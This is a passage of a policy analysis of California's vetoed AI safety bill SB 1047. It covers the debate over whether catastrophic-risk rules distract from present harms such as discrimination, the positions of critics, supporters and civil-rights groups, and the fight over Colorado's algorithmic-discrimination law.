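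Bender and Alex Hanna, DAIR's research director, made the case at greater length in "AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype", an article in *Scientific American*. They pointed to wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, discrimination in housing and health care, and management software that cheats workers of wages. The magazine reprinted the article as "Theoretical AI Harms Are a Distraction" in its issue for February 2024, the month Wiener introduced SB 1047.

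The argument combines several independent claims, one of which is that the dangers are speculative. Hanna and Bender compared language models to "enormous Magic 8 Balls" whose answers people mistake for understanding. They dismissed much corporate research as junk science, partly because OpenAI would not disclose its training data, so outsiders could not check whether a model had solved a new problem or had already seen the answer. The Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan were milder. Fortune (2023) reported their complaint that the pause letter focused on speculative threats and offered nothing against misinformation, the unpaid use of artists' work or leaks of personal data.

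The complaint about secrecy was fair. The description of the models has become less convincing, since later models have solved math and programming problems whose answers were not in their training data. It was also a much stronger argument against fears of a machine turning on humanity than against most of the disasters listed in SB 1047, because a model doesn't need to understand anything to give a terrorist correct instructions for growing a pathogen.

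The scholars also thought that warnings of doom flattered the companies, which wanted investors and customers to believe their products were very powerful. *I also urge you to read this just-published message* (Axbom, 2023) reproduced a passage in which Bender and her Stochastic Parrots co-authors made this point. They wrote that such language leads people to trust systems like ChatGPT uncritically and to blame the machine for what its makers do, whereas "accountability properly lies not with the artifacts but with their builders." Bender was still making a similar argument in May 2026, when she told the BBC that the companies' warnings belonged to a "pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power" (Tech Policy Lab, *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says*, 2026).

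The argument that talk of catastrophe is advertising may explain why some executives signed the 2023 statement on extinction, but it fits SB 1047 poorly. Lovely reported that Google, Meta and OpenAI all opposed the bill. If such talk was good advertising, it was much less attractive once it came with audits and penalties. The bill also placed its duties on developers, who were the ones Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who co-wrote "Stochastic Parrots," wanted to hold accountable.

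The argument also concerned the people AI was already hurting. "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have," Mitchell told Reuters in *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*. In May 2023, a week after Geoffrey Hinton left Google to warn about AI, Gebru, internet scholar Safiya Noble and other advocates published an open letter. They objected that technology executives had defined media coverage of AI's risks while the harms fell disproportionately on the signatories' own communities, according to Free Press' *Digital-Justice and Human-Rights Experts from Across the Globe Raise Concerns*.

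In a discussion for Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, Gebru said that CNN had asked Hinton about her concerns over language models and that he had called them minuscule compared to his. She also argued that the mission of saving humanity flattered billionaires such as Elon Musk because it let them treat racial discrimination in their own factories as a small matter. This part of the argument doesn't depend on how likely a catastrophe is. A man arrested because of a faulty face match has the same claim on lawmakers' help whether or not a model can help someone build a weapon.

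For a legislature, the objection's most important claim is that catastrophic risk takes up scarce time. Hanna and Bender wrote that corporate research reports "misdirect regulatory attention to imaginary scenarios". In October 2023, Human Rights Watch joined 86 other human-rights and civil-rights groups in urging Congress to center its work on AI's current effects (Human Rights Watch, *US*, 2023). *AI Harms Are Already Here*, from the research institute Data & Society, asked for laws protecting people "from the harms of AI systems now" and suggested starting with the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, five principles that the White House had published in 2022.

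The objection depends on the claim that a law against catastrophic risk takes something away from other laws. If it takes nothing away, a law against an imaginary risk is merely useless. A law against a real risk could still crowd out something more urgent.

Some people who worked on present harms thought lawmakers did not have to choose between addressing those harms and addressing future risks. In 2023 Alondra Nelson, who had led the White House office that wrote the Blueprint, shared a statement on AI harms that Gebru had also signed. VentureBeat reported that Nelson added that her working group at the Institute for Advanced Study believed present harms and "uncertain hazards and risks on the horizon" both warranted urgent attention.

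The AI Now Institute, a New York group that studies the power of technology companies, was more concerned with which companies the law should cover. In April 2023 its researchers, with colleagues from DAIR and elsewhere, published the *GPAI Policy Brief* on the European Union's AI Act. They argued that general-purpose models carry risks of their own, and that lawmakers should regulate the companies that develop them as well as the businesses that use them. Otherwise a developer could profit from a model while its customers were held responsible for the harm. They had mostly present harms in mind, but SB 1047 also put the main burden on the developer.

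### Who used the argument against SB 1047

The 2023 statements were about the pause letter, the extinction statement and European law, so they do not show how Gebru, Bender, Narayanan, Kapoor or AI Now regarded SB 1047. A scholar with these views could have rejected the bill for addressing imaginary risks, or welcomed its audits, published safety protocols and whistleblower protections as ways to hold AI developers accountable. The critics who explicitly applied the distraction argument to SB 1047 were a computer scientist with a start-up, an investor and a member of Congress.

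The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li came closest to the fairness tradition. She co-directs Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI and helped found AI4ALL, a nonprofit that tries to bring more women and minorities into the field. On August 6, 2024, Li (2024) argued in *‘The Godmother of AI’ says California’s well-intended AI bill will harm* that SB 1047 would punish developers for other people's misuse of their models, frighten programmers away from open-source work, and deprive universities of models to study. She added that, "most alarmingly," the bill did not address harms such as bias and deepfakes.

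She was right that the bill did not address bias or deepfakes, but she spent only one sentence on the point before turning to the bill's threshold for computing power. She did not propose a law on either problem as an alternative. She asked for more public investment in AI research and offered to work with Wiener on different legislation.

The Carnegie Endowment (2024) cited Li as an example of disagreement from civil society and the public sector, but she also had a start-up, World Labs. Lovely pointed out that Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that was fighting the bill, had recently backed the company, and that Fortune had published her article without mentioning the investment. Fortune (2024) reported in September that World Labs had raised $230 million. Li's financial tie to an opponent of the bill is a good reason to check her claims against the bill's text, but not to dismiss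 them.

Li's claim about open source misread the bill. She feared that a "kill switch" would let developers delete programs that other people had downloaded and built on, but the shutdown duty covered only copies the developer controlled. Brookings listed the shutdown duty among the provisions that opponents had misrepresented. In *Dear Fei-Fei,* the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus answered her point about misuse. He wrote that the bill did not ask developers to predict every use of a model, only to take reasonable precautions against a few very serious harms. Marcus is a well-known skeptic of large language models, and his support shows that someone could doubt the industry's hype and still defend the bill. Bengio (2024), writing in Fortune nine days after Li, called the bill "a positive and reasonable step" for both safety and innovation.

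### Andrew Ng: applications and technology

Andrew Ng, a former Google executive who teaches at Stanford, said in an interview for KQED's *California's Most Contested AI Bill Is Up for a Vote* that the bill would not make AI safer because it regulated "hypothetical risks of the technology rather than concrete risks of actual applications". Ng (2024), in *Blenders Versus Bombs, or Why California’s Proposed AI Law is Bad for Everyone*, had explained the distinction with an electric motor, which can go into a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb. He argued that making motor manufacturers liable for bombs might stop some bombs but would also mean losing blenders and dialysis machines.

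Ng did want some AI laws. In TIME's *The Problem With California's AI Bill* (2024), he praised two measures that each targeted a particular use of AI: the Defiance Act, a bill against sexual deepfakes that the US Senate had passed, and the Federal Trade Commission's action against fake product reviews.

Ng's motor analogy works well for many present harms. Whether a hiring program is fair depends heavily on the employer's data and how the employer uses the scores. The analogy works less well for weapons. Anyone can buy a motor, and the motor is not what makes a bomb hard to build. A model that explains how to make a virus more contagious would supply the hard part, whatever application it ran in. SB 1047 tried to separate these cases by excluding harms to which the model had not materially contributed. Ng also objected that no developer can guarantee that nobody will misuse a model, but the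 bill never required such a guarantee, even in the stricter version he first criticized.

One of Ng's technical points also supports the other side. He wrote that nobody knew how to stop people from retraining an open model to remove its safeguards, and concluded that the bill asked too much of open-source developers. The bill would indeed have been hardest on them. But testing before release is more important for open models, because a developer cannot recall a dangerous model that thousands of people have downloaded, as it could withdraw one that ran only on its own servers.

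Ng credited Narayanan and Kapoor with the idea that safety is a property of applications, not models. They had made that argument, but that doesn't mean they shared his view of the bill. His rule also conflicts with the advice of other fairness scholars, at AI Now and DAIR, who had told European lawmakers to regulate developers as well as applications.

Ng had business interests in the outcome. He is managing general partner of AI Fund, which builds and invests in start-ups, and start-ups save money when they can use open models for free. But he doubted that AI posed a catastrophic risk before the fund existed. In 2015 he compared fear of killer robots to worrying about overpopulation on Mars.

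### Zoe Lofgren's letter and Wiener's reply

Representative Zoe Lofgren, a Silicon Valley Democrat, complained to Wiener on August 7 that the bill largely ignored misinformation, discrimination, nonconsensual deepfakes, environmental impacts and the displacement of workers (Lofgren, 2024). Her list was much like the fairness scholars' own. She saw little scientific evidence that advanced models would cause mass casualties, and she thought the science of testing them was too young to support legal duties. She supported CalCompute and the whistleblower protections but asked the legislature to put the bill aside for further study.

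Lofgren cited a 2024 paper on open models by Kapoor and colleagues, which found existing research insufficient to measure how much such models add to the danger of cyberattacks or biological weapons, compared with tools people already have. This supports her statement that the evidence was thin, but it doesn't show that the models are safe. She and Wiener mainly disagreed about what to do in the meantime. She preferred to wait for better science, while he wanted developers to run tests and keep records that outsiders could use to repeat them, which would have produced some of the evidence she found missing.

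Lovely reported that Lofgren had taken hundreds of thousands of dollars from large technology companies and venture capital, and that her daughter worked on Google's legal team. These ties might help explain why so much of her letter was about open source and California's economy. But she was correct that SB 1047 did not deal with discrimination, and her ties have no bearing on that.

Four days later, Wiener (2024) rejected the word "existential" in his reply, *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*. He wrote that the bill addressed harms such as new pathogens and attacks that shut down the power grid or the banking system, which were catastrophic "though not necessarily existential". As evidence, he cited an expert who had tested a model's knowledge of biological weapons and found that such tools had gone from worthless to "quite good" in a year. Nathan Calvin, whose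 employer co-sponsored the bill, similarly told KQED that people could support SB 1047 without believing that an AI would wake up and kill everyone.

This answers the comparison to science fiction, but the risks could still fairly be called "hypothetical", because nobody had yet used a model to cause a mass-casualty disaster and Wiener's evidence was about where the technology was heading. Lofgren also had some reason to write "existential", since the Center for AI Safety had cited its own statement on extinction when it wrote in support of the bill.

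Senator Scott Wiener's other answer was that the legislature could deal with both kinds of harm. He said that Congress often combines proposals on a subject into one large package, while California's legislature usually considers bills one at a time and rarely expects any of them to solve a whole problem. He listed nine other AI bills from the same session, including one that would have extended the crime of "revenge porn" to sexual deepfakes and several that dealt with deceptive election material. Another, AB 2930, would have required impact assessments for automated decision tools. Legislators had introduced more than 50 AI bills that session, and about 30 were still under consideration. Wiener added that some of the technology companies opposing SB 1047 also opposed some or all of the other bills. His office had separately conceded that SB 1047 "won't address all of AI's risks and harms".

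The list of pending bills is a good reply to the complaint that a single bill left out discrimination, but a weaker reply to the worry about legislators' limited time, because it doesn't show which bills they will work hardest to pass. AB 2930, the bill on the list most like Colorado's law, failed that year, though that alone doesn't show that SB 1047 was the cause.

The distraction argument also suited organizations with little interest in regulating present harms. Two days after Lofgren's letter, CalChamber (2024), the state chamber of commerce, quoted her sentence about discrimination and displaced workers in a report on opposition to the bill. The business and free-market groups that wrote to Newsom through the R Street Institute called the harms the bill targeted "entirely theoretical" because nobody had yet used a foundation model to cause mass casualties. They also cited research concluding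 that language models cannot learn new skills independently and therefore pose no existential threat. Even if that were true, it would have little bearing on the risk from a person who asks a model for help with a weapon. Fairness scholars who call a risk hypothetical usually want lawmakers to regulate something else first, while a trade association may want them to regulate less.

### Newsom's veto message

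Newsom had used similar language before the veto. On September 17, at a conference run by the software company Salesforce, he contrasted AI's demonstrable risks with its hypothetical ones and said he could not solve for everything. His formal explanation of the veto on September 29 was more complicated.

In his veto message, Newsom (2024) criticized the bill for regulating models based on their size and cost. He wrote that smaller, specialized models might be at least as dangerous, and that the bill could therefore give people "a false sense of security". He also objected that the bill did not consider whether a company used the system in a high-risk setting, for critical decisions or with sensitive data.

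The complaint about use closely matches the fairness critique. A program that wrongly rejects a tenant harms her regardless of how much computing power went into it. Colorado's law regulated AI according to its use. The complaint about small models is instead a reason to extend rules on catastrophic risk to more developers, which Hanna and Bender were not asking for.

Newsom agreed with Wiener that California "cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe" before acting, and he did not call catastrophic risk a distraction. He disagreed with people who saw no problem to solve, and he wanted safety protocols and "severe consequences for bad actors". Fortune's report that he had called for a future bill *only* on high-risk uses therefore went further than his message. He also counted threats to critical infrastructure among the "current, rapidly evolving risks" that other bills addressed. SB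 1047 covered cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, so by his own account part of the bill dealt with a present danger.

Newsom's attitude to the industry was nearly the opposite of the fairness scholars'. He began by saying proudly that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, and he worried that the bill would curtail innovation. He promised to work with ethicists, among others, but never mentioned discrimination or bias. Like Hanna and Bender, he asked for policy based on science, but they meant research free of the industry's money and influence. According to Fortune, Newsom proposed a task force led by Li, a vocal opponent of the bill who had her own AI company.

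Newsom's preference for judging AI by its use also has a weakness for the kinds of disasters SB 1047 addressed. Rules for high-risk settings can catch a biased hiring program, but they would probably miss a general chatbot that helped someone make a weapon, because the conversation could take place in an ordinary product on a home computer. His objection that the bill applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" of a large system was misleading. The bill required developers to test and secure the model as a whole, with no extra duty each time someone used it to write an email.

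Some supporters doubted Newsom's stated reasons. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz did not "buy for a second" that the governor had found the bill insufficiently comprehensive. He thought political calculation after heavy lobbying was more likely, but offered no direct evidence of Newsom's motives. Lofgren took the veto as agreement with her. In *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto* (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024), she said that rules on AI risk should be based on empirical data and that the federal government should handle the issue. Newsom agreed about the data but had written that a California-only approach "may well be warranted", especially if Congress did not act.

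Governor Newsom also wrote that in the previous 30 days he had signed more than a dozen bills on "specific, known risks" from AI. None was a general law against algorithmic discrimination like Colorado's.

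## Advocates who wanted a stronger bill, and where civil-rights groups stood

Li, Ng and Lofgren all thought SB 1047 required too much of developers. After the August amendments, some critics of the technology industry complained that the bill was too weak. The country's best-known civil-rights organizations seem to have taken no side, judging mainly by the legislature's lists of supporters and opponents.

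### Critics who thought the bill had become too weak

Carissa Véliz, an Oxford philosopher who writes about privacy and technology, posted a list of four things the bill had lost in August: lawsuits over negligent safety practices before a catastrophe, a new state agency to monitor compliance, certification under penalty of perjury, and the "reasonable assurance" standard. Marcus quoted the list in *Why California's AI safety bill should (still) be signed into law*.

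The passage only describes the changes; Marcus called them damage. Véliz somewhat overstated the first loss, as Brookings did, since injunctions remained possible, and she left out the changes that made the bill stricter. But she was right about the general direction. Senate staff wrote in their floor analysis, reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 1047* (2024), that the Assembly's amendments "drastically narrow the requirements imposed on developers". Restoring everything on Véliz's list would have brought back most of the June bill, which did no more about bias or deepfakes than the final one.

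Marcus, the cognitive scientist who had defended the bill against Li, still reluctantly supported it. He feared that companies worth billions would "make mincemeat" of the reasonable-care standard, or simply take the risk and let their lawyers deal with the consequences years later. He also thought the bill was too narrow, quoting Lofgren's complaint that it ignored misinformation, discrimination and deepfakes, and agreed that those problems still needed laws. Unlike Lofgren, he wanted the legislature to pass this bill and then many others, and he wanted Congress to act as well.

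Marcus supported the bill mainly as a deterrent. Ketan Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, told him that negligence law already applied to AI developers but could not deter people who did not know about it. Marcus hoped that companies would be more careful if courts weighed their safety protocols, and that this would prevent another case like the Ford Pinto, a 1970s car notorious for catching fire in rear-end collisions. He also valued the whistleblower protections. He feared that if the bill failed, people would conclude that large technology companies always win and would stop trying to regulate them.

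Deterrence is a reasonable argument for the weakened bill, since a company that expects to pay for a disaster has a reason to prevent one. But the civil penalties were small. For a model trained with $100 million of computing power, the maximum for a first violation was $10 million, while the bill's damage threshold for a critical harm was $500 million. Victims could also have sued under ordinary negligence law, but a very large disaster might cost more than the developer could pay. The loss of earlier enforcement mattered because liability deters least in such cases.

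Eleveld and Jaisimha (2024) were harsher in *California SB 1047*. They had founded the Transparency Coalition, a nonprofit that wants AI developers to disclose more about their training data. They had admired the February bill, although it did nothing about training data, because it imposed a duty of care on developers, created a state agency, and let the state sue negligent companies. By August 23 they thought industry lobbying had turned "a watchdog into a lapdog". They compared the new enforcement rules to holding an offshore oil company accountable for negligence only after a spill.

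The comparison fits the civil penalties well, but the rest of the bill less well. The main duties on testing, protocols and audits remained, although Eleveld and Jaisimha wrote that "requirements became suggestions". The state mainly lost ways to punish companies that carried out these duties badly. The two founders regretted losing the Frontier Model Division and the ability to sue before any harm occurred. They looked to another bill, AB 2013, to address training data.

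Marcus and the Transparency Coalition's founders also worried that legislators would pass SB 1047 and decide they had dealt with AI. This resembles the distraction argument, but it came from people who wanted a stricter law on catastrophic risk. None of them offered evidence that California's legislators behave this way. Marcus worried more that the bill's defeat would discourage future efforts, which was a reason to pass it. Eleveld and Jaisimha did not quite endorse the bill, but hoped that if it passed, later legislators would build on it.

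Consumer Watchdog, a California consumer-advocacy group, was less troubled by the amendments. In July, its *Key AI and Data Privacy Bills Move Through CA Legislature* argued, much as Gandhi did, that the bill was "calling their bluff" by enforcing what AI companies had already promised. In August, its *CA AI Bills Get Watered Down As They Move to Senate Floor* reported that the bill was somewhat weaker but its framework was intact. It also noted criticism from the left that Wiener was too close to technology businesses, partly because his bill still relied on companies to report on their own safety practices.

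### Who registered a position

Organizations can register support for or opposition to a California bill by writing to the legislative committee considering it, whose staff list their positions in the committee's analysis. Three lists cover most of SB 1047's history: the Senate Judiciary Committee's for its April 2 hearing, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's for its June 18 hearing, and the Senate's last floor analysis, which staff updated on October 7, after the veto. The table sorts the supporters roughly by type, because several of the companies also do safety research.

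| Position | April | June | October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support: AI safety groups | 15 | 13 | 15 |
| Support: companies and investors | 21 | 20 | 21 |
| Support: unions | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Support: others | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| **Total support** | **41** | **39** | **43** |
| Support if amended | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Oppose unless amended | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Oppose | 9 | 19 | 159 |

The AI safety groups on the April list ranged from the laboratory Redwood Research to student clubs at Harvard and MIT. Most of the companies were small AI firms. The only union body was a district council of ironworkers, although committee staff wrote that "a host of tech companies and labor organizations" supported the bill. The other four supporters were the sponsors Encode Justice and Economic Security Project Action; the progressive network Indivisible CA StateStrong; and ForHumanity, a nonprofit that writes AI auditing standards.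 All nine opponents were business associations.

By June, SEIU California, the Latino Community Foundation and Chapman University had joined the supporters. Five April supporters, including the ironworkers and the Future of Life Institute, were missing from the Assembly's list. All 19 opponents again represented business, but some, such as the California Land Title Association and the Flasher Barricade Association, had no obvious interest in frontier models. The state chamber of commerce had written on behalf of a coalition of trade associations, and many of these groups had probably just added their names to its letter.

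The October list of supporters consists of the 41 from April plus the Latino Community Foundation and the Los Angeles Area Chamber of Commerce. The opposition had grown much larger, to 159. Nearly 140 of these were companies or investors, mostly start-ups but also including the start-up investor Y Combinator. The rest were a dozen business associations, eight policy groups, most of which favored free markets, and San Francisco's mayor, London Breed.

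Seven well-known organizations that might have been expected to take an interest in an important AI bill are on neither the April nor the October list: the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), the NAACP, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), Oakland Privacy, TechEquity, Common Sense Media and the California Labor Federation. EFF and Oakland Privacy, which both campaign against surveillance, appear in June under "support if amended".

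TechEquity, which works on technology's effects on housing and jobs, also appears in the June analysis, but not as a supporter. Staff quoted its general principles for AI policy, including that developers should have to show that their tools do no harm. SB 1047 applied a similar idea to critical harms, but TechEquity had not written the principles about this bill. Among the registered supporters, the Latino Community Foundation came closest to being a civil-rights organization.

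### The Electronic Frontier Foundation's conditional support

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (2024) took a "support if amended" position in a March 26 letter to the Senate Judiciary Committee. The amendment it wanted would have removed all of SB 1047's safety rules and left only CalCompute, the public computing cluster. Despite that label, EFF was much closer to the opponents than to the supporters on the bill's main purpose.

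Hayley Tsukayama made the distraction argument in EFF's letter months before Li or Lofgren did, writing that a focus on long-term catastrophe "pulls attention away from AI-enabled harms that are directly before us". EFF had a long record of defending civil liberties, so the argument did not come only from people with business interests or political ties to the industry. But Tsukayama gave it only one sentence in a letter that was mostly about vague definitions, penalties, privacy and government power.

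Some of the complaints about vagueness were justified. The March bill counted "a sustained sequence of unsafe behavior" by a model without a user's request as a safety incident, but did not define the phrase. By June, the bill had dropped the phrase and counted only incidents that demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm. Tsukayama also asked who would decide which other threats were of "comparable severity" to the listed ones. The final bill kept that clause, so courts would have had to interpret it.

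The letter was less convincing on penalties. Tsukayama wrote that the bill would punish developers criminally for wrongly predicting that a model was safe. But the criminal penalty was for perjury, which requires knowingly making a false statement, not an honest mistake. She also borrowed an example from Narayanan and Kapoor, who had noted that a model cannot refuse to write phishing emails without refusing to write ordinary emails, because the malicious part is usually on the linked website. This is a good argument against expecting a model to block every misuse. It is weaker against a bill about mass casualties and $500 million cyberattacks, and it hardly applies to instructions for making a biological weapon.

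EFF's privacy objection was the one most specific to a digital-rights group. Companies that rented out large computing clusters would have had to identify any customer buying enough computing power to train a covered model. They would have had to keep records for seven years, including the customer's payment details, contact information and IP addresses, and give them to the state on request. They would also have had to be able to shut the customer's model down. Tsukayama feared that officials could use these powers against models with legal purposes. The final bill kept the identity check. The rule would have affected very few private individuals, because few customers could afford that much computing power, but a group that opposes government surveillance could reasonably worry about the precedent.

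On CalCompute, the Electronic Frontier Foundation agreed with Economic Security California Action that a few large companies dominated AI and that a public alternative would help. EFF insisted that the state pay for the cluster in full, so that it would not depend on the companies it was meant to compete with. The legislature kept the safety rules and left CalCompute without a budget, nearly the reverse of what EFF had asked.

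Organizations that favored open-source software had a related complaint. On August 8, Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, wrote to Wiener with EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, and Hugging Face, which hosts open models. They shared the bill's goals but thought its text would harm open-source developers. Mozilla's *Statement on SB 1047* (2024), from the same month, thanked Wiener for many improvements but warned that the bill would make AI less safe and concentrate it further in a few large companies. It also objected that nothing required the state to update its computing thresholds as models proved safe. The final bill did require yearly regulations updating the definition of a covered model, but did not guarantee that the threshold would rise. None of the three organizations is on either side of the October list.

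### What the lists leave out

Besides Mozilla, the October list omits SAG-AFTRA and NOW, which wrote to Newsom in September, and SEIU California, which had registered its support with the Assembly. None of the three lists includes the California Labor Federation (by then called the California Federation of Labor Unions), which the bill's sponsors counted as a supporter, or Consumer Watchdog, which had published a support letter. Google, Meta and OpenAI all opposed the bill but are not among the 159 listed opponents. The Los Angeles Area Chamber of Commerce appears on the October list as both a supporter and an opponent.

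The Senate's staff seem to have added a few names to the April list of supporters without including everyone who had written to the Assembly or the governor. The Assembly's judiciary and appropriations committees also considered the bill, so a group could have registered a position only there. A missing name is therefore weak evidence of what an organization thought.

Judging by the public campaign over SB 1047, the ACLU and the NAACP probably did not campaign prominently for or against the bill. The sponsors publicized the unions, actors and women's groups that joined them, and would very likely have publicized an endorsement from either organization. Opponents who complained that the bill ignored discrimination would have been just as glad to quote a civil-rights group.

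Their reasons are harder to establish. Biological weapons and attacks on the power grid are far from the usual work of a civil-rights organization, so some may not have cared much about the bill. Others may have lacked the staff to analyze it in a session with more than 50 AI bills. A group that liked the whistleblower protections but shared EFF's concerns about customer records might have found it easiest to take no position.

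Groups that were silent on SB 1047 in 2024 did not necessarily oppose laws on catastrophic risk. In 2025, TechEquity Action and Common Sense Media supported SB 53, Wiener's successor bill, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 53 (Wiener)* records Oakland Privacy's support as well.

### AB 2930 as a competing priority

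Rights groups may also have been busy with AB 2930, which would have required companies to assess automated decision tools every year and to tell people when such a tool would help make a consequential decision about them. Its author, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, chaired the committee that revised SB 1047 in June, and she voted for SB 1047 on the Assembly floor. AB 2930 cleared the Senate appropriations committee in the same week of August that SB 1047 cleared the Assembly's, so a small advocacy group would have had to choose where to spend its time.

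The best test of this explanation would be to compare the two bills' registered supporters. If the ACLU and the NAACP registered support for AB 2930 but not SB 1047, they probably chose not to support SB 1047. If they registered on neither, a lack of staff or interest is more likely. Consumer Watchdog's articles name only a few of the people and organizations involved in AB 2930, which is not enough for this comparison.

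AB 2930, a bill against algorithmic discrimination, could not count on support from every advocate of digital rights. Workday, which sells software for managing employees, had circulated a model bill to legislators in several states, and AB 2930 contained similar wording. A Workday lobbyist said the company was "pleased to have contributed to its development". Consumer Watchdog reported criticism from privacy advocates, who had reason to fear that companies could exploit a clause limiting the bill to tools "specifically" designed to control a decision. Bauer-Kahan later removed that clause. The California Privacy Protection Agency, a state regulator, hesitated to support the bill and wanted the power to enforce it.

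Consumer Watchdog reported that amendments in August limited AB 2930 to employment, dropping housing, health care and financial services, and took enforcement away from the attorney general. A group that cared most about housing discrimination then no longer had its reason to support the bill, which later failed.

Evelina Ayrapetyan, a fellow at the Center for AI and Digital Policy, testified for AB 2930 in July and later co-signed a letter asking Newsom to sign SB 1047. In *Time for California to Act on Algorithmic Discrimination*, published the day after the veto, Ayrapetyan (2024) complained that SB 1047 had drawn national attention while less famous bills went largely unnoticed. She described the harms it addressed as hypothetical and those of automated decisions as "already well known". She had signed the letter eleven days earlier, so she evidently still wanted SB 1047 to become law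 even though she thought it got too much attention.

She was also unhappy about AB 2013, the training-data bill that she and the Transparency Coalition supported. It originally covered automated decision tools, but legislators narrowed it to generative AI. The narrower version passed both houses with no votes against it. Ayrapetyan attributed the legislature's trouble with automated decisions to the number of industries that use them, lawmakers' lack of expertise, and existing privacy laws that gave people some protection. She did not claim that SB 1047 had caused AB 2930 to fail.

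## Who fought over Colorado's law, and how far AI safety groups took part

There is little record of the American Civil Liberties Union or the NAACP taking part in the fight over SB 1047. Colorado's SB 24-205 dealt with discrimination, which both organizations are known for fighting. Unions, consumer groups, digital-rights groups, banks, insurers, hospitals and several of the largest technology companies took part in the debate over the Colorado bill. Almost none of the organizations that had written to California's legislature about weapons and cyberattacks did.

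### Four weeks in spring 2024

Senate Majority Leader Robert Rodriguez, a Denver Democrat, introduced the bill on April 10, 2024, and the legislature passed it on May 8, the last day of its session. The bill came out of a bipartisan group of state legislators that Connecticut Senator James Maroney had formed because Congress was not acting, according to The Sum & Substance's *Legislators give first nod to precedent-setting artificial intelligence regulation bill* (2024). The Colorado Sun (2024) reported that Rodriguez had worked with colleagues in Connecticut on common wording so that states would not each write their own rules. Connecticut's House did not pass that state's bill before its own session ended, also on May 8.

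When the Senate Judiciary Committee heard the Colorado bill on April 24, the only witnesses who supported it as written were a group of students, whose arrival surprised Rodriguez. Founders of AI start-ups said they might have to leave the state. Logan Cerkovnik of Thumper AI, a Colorado company, called the bill a de facto ban on releasing open-source models. The Denver Metro Chamber of Commerce (2024), which represents more than 1,000 businesses, opposed it too.

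So did Chamber of Progress (2024), a technology trade association, although it wrote that Rodriguez was "justly concerned with civil rights abuses". Its witness, Kouri Marshall, told the senators that as a Black American he knew discrimination well, but that people can't always tell what or who caused a biased result. He wanted the state to strengthen its existing civil-rights laws instead.

The Colorado AFL-CIO, a labor federation, opposed the bill for the opposite reason. Its lobbyist, Kjersten Forseth, thought it relied too much on companies to report on themselves and made it too easy for them to claim they had been careful. She called self-regulation in the name of innovation "a cloak with a dagger hidden in it". The ACLU, the attorney general's office and the governor's technology office asked for changes. The committee advanced the bill 3–2 along party lines.

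A House committee took up the bill on the evening of Saturday, May 4. The Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary for SB24-205* (2024) lists 17 witnesses, of whom one supported the bill, four opposed it, one was neutral and 11 wanted amendments. The supporter was January Montano of January's Advisory Group. The opponents included Forseth and Alejandra Beatty, who spoke for a Boulder labor council and the Alphabet Workers Union, whose members work for Google's parent company. Those asking for amendments included the ACLU of Colorado and associations of bankers, insurers, hospitals and technology companies.

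*Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a compilation of lobbyists' official disclosures by the bill-tracking site FastDemocracy, lists Consumer Reports, the product-testing and consumer-advocacy organization, as the only client that supported the bill. Google, Microsoft, Salesforce, Uber and two airlines were among the many companies that wanted amendments. The AFL-CIO went from opposing the bill to seeking amendments on May 4, then to monitoring it on May 6. A Teamsters local and the state's branch of the American Federation of Teachers (AFT) also dropped their opposition in the last days of the session, but a railroad engineers' union did not.

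### What rights advocates disliked in the draft

In written testimony to the Senate committee, BSA (2024), a trade association for business-software companies such as Microsoft, Salesforce and Workday, praised much of the bill, including its impact assessments and its ban on private lawsuits. But the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a nonprofit that works on civil rights and civil liberties online, also in written testimony, found serious faults in nearly every part of it.

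One reason was where the text came from. CDT wrote that the Connecticut working group behind the original bill had four members from industry and none from unions, civil-rights groups or other public-interest groups. It added that key sections followed Workday's model bill almost word for word, as parts of California's AB 2930 did.

CDT's most practical objection concerned which systems the bill covered. The April draft applied only to systems that a company had "specifically developed and marketed", or specifically modified, to make a consequential decision or be a substantial factor in one. Suppose a vendor sells a program that scores job applicants and says in its brochure that the score is only advice. An employer buys it and has a manager approve whatever it recommends. Both companies could then claim that the law did not apply to them. A rejected applicant could hardly challenge that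 claim, because a company that considered itself exempt would not have to tell her about the program.

CDT also wanted companies to explain unfavorable decisions, hire independent auditors for their impact assessments, and face lawsuits from the people they harmed. It asked for a role for the Colorado Civil Rights Division, the state agency that handles discrimination complaints. Cerkovnik, an unlikely ally, shared CDT's concern about loopholes. He pointed out that the bill exempted systems meant for a "narrow procedural task", and that a program that summarized résumés in a biased way might qualify.

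Rights advocates had won several of these points by the time the bill passed. The final text covered any AI output that assisted in a decision and could change it. People could get an explanation, correct wrong data and appeal. Companies could withhold trade secrets, but no longer anything they chose to call confidential. The advocates lost ground on enforcement. The April draft had let local district attorneys enforce the law, but the final text allowed only the attorney general to do so.

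Forseth and CDT's chief executive, Alexandra Givens, praised the law in the sponsors' June press release, Manny for Colorado's *Colorado Passes First-in-the-Nation Artificial Intelligence Consumer Protection Law* (2024). Forseth, who had warned of a hidden dagger six weeks earlier, said the law "promotes equity and transparency". Sponsors choose favorable quotations, but the unions' changed lobbying positions show that the shift was real, though the same organizations made clear later that year that it was incomplete.

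### The coalition and its demands

In late 2024, 13 organizations signed a letter, published by the Consumer Federation of America, that called the law a "welcome step" and asked Colorado to make it stronger. Six were based in the state: the Colorado affiliates of the ACLU, the AFL-CIO and the AFT, along with Teamsters Local 455, the Colorado Fiscal Institute and Towards Justice. The national signatories were the Consumer Federation, CDT, Consumer Reports, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), TechEquity Action, the Center for American Progress and the American Association of People with Disabilities.

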